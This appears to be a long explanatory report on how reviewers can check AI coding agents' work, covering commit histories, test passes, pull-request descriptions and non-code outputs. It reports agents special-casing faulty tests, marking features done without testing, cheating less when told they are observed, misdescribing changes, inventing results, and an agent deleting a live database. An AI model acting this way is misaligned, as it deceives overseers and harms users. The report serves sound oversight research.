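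The feature list is less reliable than the commits because the agent itself marks a feature as passing. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as passing without testing them properly. Its results improved greatly once it had tools to use the website as a visitor would. It still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them had more bugs. The instructions forbid the agent to remove or edit the checks, and Anthropic stores the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format doesn't prevent such edits, but a diff will reveal them if the list is in the repository.

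In a follow-up, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic added a separate agent to test the application, because agents tended to praise their own work when asked to assess it. The company also removed parts of the harness as its models improved. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent no longer had to work through one feature at a time, and Prabaker and Wilson report a coherent build that ran for two hours without a break. They also note that the long feature list could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Anthropic had introduced the small steps to make up for a weakness of the model, but they are useful to a reviewer whether or not the model has that weakness. Teams that want small commits may have to ask for them even when the agent can work without them.

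### Outsiders check Cursor's browser

When a repository is public, strangers can do the same checks as a colleague. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported an experiment with hundreds of agents. Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin described this as building a browser from scratch, showed the browser displaying a page and linked to the source code on GitHub.

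Two days after the announcement, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported trying to build the browser in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The compiler, which turns source code into a working application, stopped with 34 errors. CI runs on the main branch were failing, recent pull requests had been merged despite failed checks, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had also provided no build instructions and hadn't named any commit that worked. The programmer acknowledged that Cursor never explicitly claimed to have a functioning browser, but argued that its post gave that impression.

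Cursor soon added instructions. Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window, which he describes in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon. Willison's own blog was legible, although a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He called the results very impressive. Within five days of the announcement, outsiders had found that the published code didn't compile and that a later version could display real web pages. They didn't need the agents' logs for either finding.

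Lin explained the broken commits in an interview about the browser, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once and making thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them down, so Cursor tolerated small errors, which the agents usually fixed a few commits later. Lin said the errors stayed at a stable rate and didn't accumulate.

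This is compatible with what the critic found. At more than a thousand commits an hour, 100 commits cover less than six minutes, and new errors may appear as fast as agents fix the old ones. But 100 commits out of nearly 30,000 are too few to support the critic's further suggestion that the browser had never compiled. The critic also guessed that the agents had never run the compiler's checks. Commits can't confirm or refute this, because they don't record which commands an agent ran. When Lin later demonstrated the system, the agents' activity log did include the command that runs these checks, but that was a different run.

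Allowing broken commits makes the history harder for later reviewers to search. A binary search through 30,000 commits should take 15 tests, but it becomes much less precise when long stretches of the history don't compile.

Readers could also use the repository to check the claim that the project was built "from scratch". Its list of dependencies included Taffy, a library that does part of the page layout, and QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen such libraries themselves and that the instructions hadn't specified which parts to write anew. An agent had apparently added QuickJS as a stopgap while others were still building the project's own engine.

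Google made a similar announcement in May 2026, that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, but it gave outsiders much less to work with. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that Google did not release the code, the logs or the prompt, which was many thousands of lines long, so nobody else could evaluate the result. With the code, researchers could have judged its quality and checked whether parts were copied from the many operating systems that students have put online. They would still have needed other records to learn how many attempts had failed before the final run and whether anybody had restarted the agents by hand.

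### Very large diffs and squashed history

Reading a diff saves time only if it is much shorter than the log. Cursor also used its agents to move its own editor from one interface framework to another. The work took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 1,275 hours, or 32 working weeks, to read the change. Much of such a change is repetitive, so in practice a reviewer would sample it and rely heavily on tests. Lin reported that the change had passed CI and early checks but "still needs careful review".

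Many small changes can add up to the same burden. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold and that source control became its biggest development bottleneck. Within five months the company moved to its own version control system, which can speed up merging but doesn't help reviewers read the changes faster.

Reviewers lose detail when a team squashes commits, combining several into one. Many teams do this when they merge a pull request, to keep the main history short. If an agent made 40 commits while rebuilding the shop's checkout, the main branch will then contain one commit with all the changes. A halving search can trace a fault to the checkout rebuild but not to the step that caused it, and every line the agent changed has the same general commit message. If the agent committed a failing test before its fix, the main history no longer shows that order.

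When an agent's intermediate commits mostly don't build, one squashed commit that compiles is more useful than 40 separate ones in a binary search for the commit that introduced a bug. Teams can get some of the benefits of both short and detailed histories by squashing the commits but keeping the original branch, which preserves the individual steps. The reflog is a poor substitute for that branch because it exists only in the copy of the repository where the agent worked and is lost when somebody deletes that copy.

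### Actions that leave no diff

An agent with access to more than the repository can delete database records, send an email, make a payment or change who may log in to a server, and none of this appears in a diff. A diff also doesn't show whether the agent read a password or a customer's file. A reviewer could therefore approve a small, correct pull request from a run that did serious damage elsewhere.

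In April 2026 an agent did such damage at PocketOS, a start-up. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, running in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was working on a routine task when it deleted the production database, the live database the business depended on, and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and that the agent apologised afterwards.

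None of Git's protections applies to an action like this. A branch separates versions of the code, but the agent reached the live database directly. A rule that requires approval before a merge has no effect because the action involves no merge. Reverting a commit restores the code but not the data in the database. Even someone watching would not have had time to read the command and intervene within nine seconds.

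Recovery then depends on backups that the agent couldn't reach, and these may be incomplete. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

In both cases the agent admitted what it had done, but an admission is only the agent's own account, and an agent that doesn't realise it is working on a live system has no reason to make one. A reviewer who wants to know what an agent did outside the repository has to look in the log for the commands it issued, or in records kept by the service it used, such as a database's audit trail or a mailbox's sent folder.

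## Do a passing test run and a clear summary show that the work is right?

In the online shop example, the CI service reported 148 passed tests and no failures, and the pull request had a short, clear description, but the invoice still charged €4.90 for shipping on a €50 order. A busy reviewer may have little more to go on than the test results and the description. How much the reviewer can conclude from them depends on what the tests cover, who wrote the tests, and how often a faulty change would have passed them and come with an equally confident summary.

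### What a pass establishes

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for certain inputs, on one machine, on one occasion. To conclude that the change is right, a reviewer also has to assume that the code works on untested inputs, that the expected result is what the user wanted, and that the agent didn't tailor the code to the test or change the test just to make it pass.

Tests exercise only part of what a program can do, and that part shrinks as the program grows unless somebody keeps adding tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how this affects agents' work on 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own solution, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, most of them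 for a single feature. Afterwards the researchers ran hidden tests that combined the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already required such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The researchers then calculated a gap for each program:

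Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

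The gap may arise partly because the long tasks had fewer visible tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long tasks had 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. They apply the term to different kinds of behaviour. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs. Other agents built features that worked separately but didn't share data properly, which looks more like ordinary unfinished work. In both cases, the tests pass but the user's program doesn't work.

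When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose the shop applies the €50 threshold after discounts, but the agent assumes it applies before them. The agent will write the code and the test on that assumption, so the test will pass.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that agents' tests enforce the agents' own choices. It examines 6,724 successful agent patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The patches contained 2,717 edits that the fix didn't need. In a simulation, the researchers tried to remove these edits, using the agents' tests to decide whether each removal was safe. The tests blocked the removal of 617 edits, or 22.7%. An unneeded edit isn't necessarily an error, but a test that fails without one is checking what the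 agent happened to do, not what the issue required.

Other tests pass because they can't detect the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that in most merged agent fixes for slow code, the tests also pass on the code before the fix. This is partly to be expected, because a performance fix should leave the program's results unchanged, but such a test gives no evidence that the program is faster. The tests also didn't reliably protect the old behaviour, since nearly half of the merged fixes changed what the program did on inputs that their tests never reached.

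### How often agents cheat to pass

An agent can also make tests pass dishonestly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways, including changing tests or their expected outputs and writing code that works only for the visible tests. Suppose one of the shop's tests mistakenly expects a shipping charge of €4.90 on an €80 order. An agent could delete the test, or it could add a line to the shop's code that charges €4.90 whenever the total is exactly €80. With that line, all tests would pass, but customers with €80 orders would pay for shipping. An honest agent would report that the test contradicts the rule.

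ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks with tests like this one, makes cheating easy to count because no correct solution can pass. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models from the 5.5 generation on ImpossibleBench's programming problems. Each problem had two versions, one with a single test whose expected value was wrong and one with two tests that contradicted each other.

| Model | Cheated when one test was wrong | Cheated on all impossible tasks |
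|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

No model passed a problem whose tests contradicted each other, because one special case can't satisfy both. In every cheat, the agent fitted its code to the faulty test and left no edited test behind, although the rules allowed edits. A reviewer who only checked whether the test files had changed would have missed every cheat. Ghosh found 55 cheats when counting further runs in which the agents knew that an AI would review them. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test, so it wasn't giving up after a long struggle.

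Adding one sentence to the instructions made Sonnet cheat much less. On the same 60 problems with one wrong test, it cheated 22 times without an added sentence, 8 times when told that an AI would read the log, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, 6 times when told "This session is recorded," and once when told not to special-case tests. Its success on the original, solvable problems did not change.

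Anthropic has measured higher cheating rates on its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45%. An instruction against cheating lowered the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The problems differ from Ghosh's, so the figures don't show whether the later models improved.

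These rates all come from tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, so they probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually available. But real projects also contain faulty tests, and reviewers seldom know which ones are faulty.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises reviewers to look at changes to the tests and CI settings before reading any other code. It says they should ask for a justification if the agent removed, renamed or skipped a test, lowered the share of code that tests must cover, or added `|| true` to a test command, which makes a failed run count as a success. These checks are quick and worth doing, but they wouldn't have caught Sonnet's special cases. Those were in the program itself, so a reviewer has to read the diff to find them.

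### How much a pass should change a reviewer's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth as evidence. The probability that a change is right, given that it passed, is

P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(pass | right) × P(right) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are right, and 95% of those pass the tests. The other 5% fail for reasons such as an unreliable test. The table shows what happens to 1,000 changes if 30% of the wrong ones pass and if 80% do. The numbers are invented for illustration.

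| | Wrong changes pass 30% of the time | Wrong changes pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right changes that pass | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Wrong changes that pass | 90 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Chance that a change is right after a pass | 665 ÷ 755 = 88% | 665 ÷ 905 = 73% |
| Chance that a change is right after a failure | 35 ÷ 245 = 14% | 35 ÷ 95 = 37% |

With the better tests, a pass raises the chance that the change is right from 70% to 88%. With the weaker tests, the chance rises only to 73%, so the reviewer learns very little. The green mark looks the same in both cases and doesn't show how often wrong changes pass. A team can estimate this by breaking the code on purpose, as in Fowler's thought experiment, and counting how often the tests fail.

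A second set of tests can help if its author makes different mistakes. If it has the same pass rates as the better tests above and its errors are independent of theirs, passing both sets raises the chance that the change is right from about 88% to 96%. But if both sets come from the same misreading of the task, nearly every wrong change that passes one will pass the other, and the chance stays at about 88%. Fifty more tests from the agent that wrote the code may therefore add less evidence than one test written by someone else.

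### METR's study of project maintainers

In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which people reviewed code that had already passed automated tests. The code came from agents' fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes by running tests. Four active maintainers of the projects involved reviewed the fixes. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

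The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, of which 265 had passed the grader's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, either accepted each one or requested further work, and gave a main reason for each refusal.

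The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, although the projects had merged every one. Reviewers evidently differ in what they will accept, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the grader, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average difference was 34.9 points.

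METR tested five models. The grader passed 30 of the 95 fixes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers' reasons for refusing a fix fell into three main groups:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
- The fix broke other code.
- The fix did not solve the issue, or had bugs of its own.

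The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more fixes that passed the tests without solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many fixes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed, and their main fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

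Some of the rejected fixes worked, but the maintainer wanted better code, so the study doesn't show that half of the passing fixes were wrong. The maintainers also estimated how close each fix was to something they would merge. When METR counted every fix that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were still about half their scores from the grader, so the rejections were not just about finishing touches.

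Some features of the study worked against the agents. They had one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that a human contributor would normally get, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, and they had no CI results and knew only that the changes had passed an automatic grader. Other features helped the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the changes were small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

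METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference is no longer significant when only models that were the best available at their release are compared. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the much stronger models from 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

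A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change does what its description claims, either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 9 of the 30 merged performance fixes brought no significant gain on the main workload or made it slower.

### Do agents describe their changes accurately?

Agents write fluent descriptions, and on average these match the code about as well as people's do. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) drew on 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 by people, most of them from the first half of 2025. They scored random samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. For commit messages, they had a language model write a new message from the diff alone and measured how similar it was in meaning to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. They then compared each pull request's description with its commit messages in the same way.

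| Comparison | Agents (median) | People (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message with the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pull request description with the commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Agents described single commits slightly better than people did, but people summarized whole pull requests slightly better. GPT-4o also graded agents' commit messages higher, with a median of 4 out of 10 against 2 for people's. This may be because programmers often write very short messages, which can be vague without being false.

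The scores compare a description with commit messages that the agent also wrote, so a false description can still score well. The shop's agent claimed in its pull request that customers now get free shipping on "every order of €50 or more", which fits its commit message. The invoice makes the claim false, but neither text mentions the invoice, so the description would probably score well. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

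Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that clearly don't fit their diffs. Their program gives each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. File types measures whether the agent changed the sorts of file it mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the kind of work. Of 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below 0.61, the threshold for a serious mismatch.

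The program flags some pull requests wrongly and misses some real mismatches. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. In that sample, 74% of the pull requests the program flagged were real mismatches, and it found 55% of all the mismatches. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 550 descriptions (2.4%) would be seriously misleading. This is only a rough correction, because the researchers chose the 600 to include a wide range of scores.

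The researchers also classified 432 partial and complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes the agent had not made. In 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished.

Projects merged 28.3% of pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80% of the rest. Most of this difference comes from one agent, so it isn't good evidence that reviewers usually notice a false description. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 8 of these. Many may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, projects merged 62% of mismatched pull requests (107 of 172) and 82% of the rest, so a misleading description usually didn't prevent a merge.

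### What agents leave out

A reviewer can catch a false claim by comparing the description with the diff, but an omission leaves no claim to check. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned it in the text they wrote while working. They mostly wrote no visible text, so they omitted the cheating rather than lied about it.

After each run, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 reports on cheats, including three by Haiku, the model disclosed the special case. In one, it wrote that the code passed every test, "but only because I hard-coded one test input". A judge model that read only these reports identified all 55 cheats, while fixed rules that searched the tool calls and file changes found 27.

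Asking the agent for a report therefore takes little effort and can be very informative. But these agents apparently knew what they had done and had no instruction to hide it. An agent that has misread a requirement without noticing can't report the mistake.

Reviewers can check some claims against the log. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding model, defines an "unverified success claim" as a final message saying that tests pass when the log contains no passing run. A program could look for such claims. It would miss the false claim by the shop's agent, which said that all tests passed after running 12 of 149, because that agent's log does contain a passing run.

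Developers report that newer models make fewer false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent models, because it more often went along with instructions to assert minor falsehoods. For the previous generation, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic found dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If such gains carry over to everyday work, summaries will become more useful for deciding where to look, but reviewers will also find incorrect summaries more convincing.

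### What reviewers want to see

Many reviewers say they already treat agents' work with suspicion. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 pull requests by AI. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the AI's changes less, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them.

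| Answer | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what convinces me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what convince me | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| I run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
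| I rewrite part of the logic myself to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| I stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers use tests more often for an AI's change but are less often satisfied by them. A reviewer can run the agent's tests to learn how the code behaves and still doubt that they cover the right cases. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Among those who found an AI's changes harder to approve, the most common explanation was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as its business rules or earlier design decisions. The AI would often lack the same knowledge when writing tests.

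Respondents also wanted a person to vouch for the change. For AI changes, 33.9% found it especially useful for somebody to state that they could explain and maintain the code, compared with 16.3% for human changes. Just naming a maintainer was no more popular for AI changes than for human ones, presumably because a name is of little use if that person hasn't understood the code.

This is what reviewers say they do, and their behaviour may differ. Asking them about human and AI authors side by side may also have encouraged them to draw a contrast. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

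Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found a sign that reviewers can be too easily satisfied. They first measured how often agents write new code for something the project can already do. In each of 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, they looked for the new function that most resembled an existing one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Duplicated code works at first and can pass every test, but it causes trouble later when a programmer corrects a rule in one place and overlooks the copy. The shop's invoice bug is an example, because the code compared the total with 50 in two places.

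The researchers then used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

The study's data don't establish the claim in GitHub's review guide that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code. The study measured duplication in one project and emotions in many, so it doesn't show that reviewers were pleased with the same code that contained the duplicates. Comments on agents' work also showed more sadness, and the emotion model was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical remarks. Reviewers might write neutral comments because they are less vigilant, or simply because they have less reason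 to get angry with a machine.

The study and the survey don't contradict each other, because a reviewer can distrust agents in general and still find nothing to object to in a tidy diff, especially when the fault is in code the diff leaves out.

### What makes evidence strong

The best evidence comes from somebody other than the agent, can be run again by anyone, and tests the requirement as the user stated it. A CI report on the agent's own tests meets only part of this standard, because the agent decided what to test. If a colleague tests the new checkout by hand, the check is independent and may cover the requirement, but somebody has to repeat it after every later change.

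Like Anthropic, GitHub recommends a new test that fails on the old code. Such a test makes a small change quicker to judge. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes using agents to repair XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. Without restrictions, the agents often produced patches of hundreds of lines. When the team made them submit a small patch with a minimal failing test, an expert could confirm within seconds that the bug was real. The expert still had to judge whether the patch was the best repair.

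A test that fails before the change and passes afterwards can still be too narrow. The shop agent's test meets GitHub's requirement, because the old code added €4.90 to a €50 order and the new code adds nothing, but it checks only the cart calculation. Suppose Ana Ruiz instead writes a test from her original request, without looking at the agent's code. Her test places an order for exactly €50 and checks the final amount the customer pays. It fails on both the old commit and the agent's commit, so she learns that the fix is incomplete without reading the log or knowing that the invoice has its own comparison.

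She also needs to keep the agent from fitting its code to her test. Ghosh did this by running hidden tests on a copy of the files after the agent had stopped working. A team can do the same by keeping a few tests outside the repository and running them only after the agent submits its change. If nobody has time to write them, a second agent could write them from the request alone, without seeing the first agent's code. If both agents run on the same model, the second may misread the request in the same way, so a person should at least check the expected results.

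Even a good independent test covers only the cases its author thought of. A machine-checked proof can cover every case, but somebody still has to check that the statement it proves is the one the user needed.

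## What takes the place of a pull request when the work is not code?

A pull request lets a programmer read a short diff, run the tests and refuse the change. Most work outside software comes with none of this. An agent that prepares a budget returns a workbook, and one that does research returns a paper. Redoing the work to check it would take away the time the agent saved. How much a reviewer can check without redoing the work depends on what the agent hands over, and it differs widely between spreadsheets, research papers and mathematical proofs.

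### Reading one formula instead of 500 cells

Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of €50 or more, and an agent fills in the shipping charge for 500 orders in a spreadsheet. The owner sees a column of zeros and 4.90s, which looks right unless she checks an order of exactly €50. But all 500 values come from one formula, `=IF(B2>50, 0, 4.9)`, and anyone who knows the rule and reads the formula can see that `>` should be `>=`.

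Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) call this kind of display a "semantic diff" in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. A semantic diff shows the operation behind a change without the long list of cells it affects. The researchers built one into Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel.

Before Pista starts, it lists its planned actions and the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit this list. Pista then works in steps and pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or has made a choice that affects later steps. At each pause the user sees a short explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the corrected one, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so the user can switch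 between the two versions to compare them. Git gives programmers much the same ability to read a change and undo it.

Many of these features came from a first study, in which eight people used a simpler version for 15 minutes to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. That version highlighted every cell a step had changed, but four participants said they still couldn't see how the changes were calculated. Five hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

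In the second study, 16 people, most of them graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet directly and then wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements and involved typical financial work, such as calculating prices from a second sheet and removing duplicate entries.

| Average | Pista | Agent with a summary only |
|---|---|---|
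| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Sabouri and colleagues report statistical significance for the last two differences but not for the first two. Participants also sent fewer prompts with Pista than with the other version, where the average was 4.00. The paper gives the Pista average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

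People therefore understood the agent's work better with Pista, but their finished spreadsheets were hardly more correct, and about half of the requirements were unmet whether or not they used it. They also trusted Pista more. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work, which is worrying when the results are hardly better. In Microsoft's studies of a browser agent, a better display also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

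Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while the agent works, and that better ways of reviewing the result afterwards won't be enough. Their study isn't a strong test of this, because the comparison group had only a summary to review. A fairer comparison would give that group the finished spreadsheet and a list of every formula the agent had entered. People also have to be present to take part, which is practical for a 15-minute task but not for a run that lasts all night. They can still review the formulas from an overnight run the next morning.

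### Right answers from the wrong method

In scientific work, an agent can get the correct number by an unacceptable method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across all the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance this fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and counted as correct, although the primer calls it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

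In an invented example, five flies speed up by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 millimetres per second, an average of 4. An agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 4, but it would have reported 1 if it had looked only at the first. One fly also can't show how much flies vary, which a biologist has to know before concluding that the light had an effect.

The laboratory's team found the shortcut only when they read through the agent's procedure. Running the same code on a second group of flies would probably have exposed it too, just as hidden tests expose a program that passes only the visible ones.

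Some checks are much faster. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis, and Ryo can tell without redoing any of it.

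The plot doesn't reveal every error, however. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, Python from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering attaches every label to the neighbouring video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

### Two research papers and the experts who rejected them

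A paper shows less of the process than a plot or a results file does. Passi and Singh point out that phrases such as "cleaned the data" can hide important decisions about which measurements to treat as errors and how much variation to accept. A reader who has only the paper can't tell whether the agent made those decisions well.

The CRUX project used a method called shadow evaluation to test whether agents can do publishable research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two finished but unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' manuscripts as they would conference submissions. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in detail without repeating the experiments.

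One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain type of prediction model had changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and a separate budget for experiments on graphics processors.

The human authors rejected both manuscripts, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the main faults by reading. In the manuscript on personas, the traits studied appeared hand-picked, and the agent gave little justification for its small set of training data. In the other, the agent tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no usable signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap". Both manuscripts were hard to follow and exceeded the conference's page limit. The graders praised the literature reviews and the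 agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and they found the initial ideas similar to their own.

But a reader of the manuscripts couldn't tell whether the agents had reported their experiments truthfully. To find out, Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had committed. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, though 7 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected them to cherry-pick results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments contradicted them.

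The logs contained five cases in which a sub-agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check such reports, caught all five before the final draft. If it had missed one, a reader would probably not have noticed, because an invented number looks the same in a table as a measured one. Pilditch and colleagues, whose 13-million-token example comes from the same project, warn that a finished paper can hide invented data, false citations and deep misunderstandings.

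Some of these faults are easier to find than others. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a reference exists, but has to read the work to know whether it supports the claim. To check a number, the reviewer needs the code and the raw output. The CRUX agents supplied a script for reproducing all their results, which is the closest a research paper comes to a test run. Running it could take a great deal of computing time, and a reviewer who got matching numbers would know only that the code produces them, not that the experiment answers the question, which is where both manuscripts failed.

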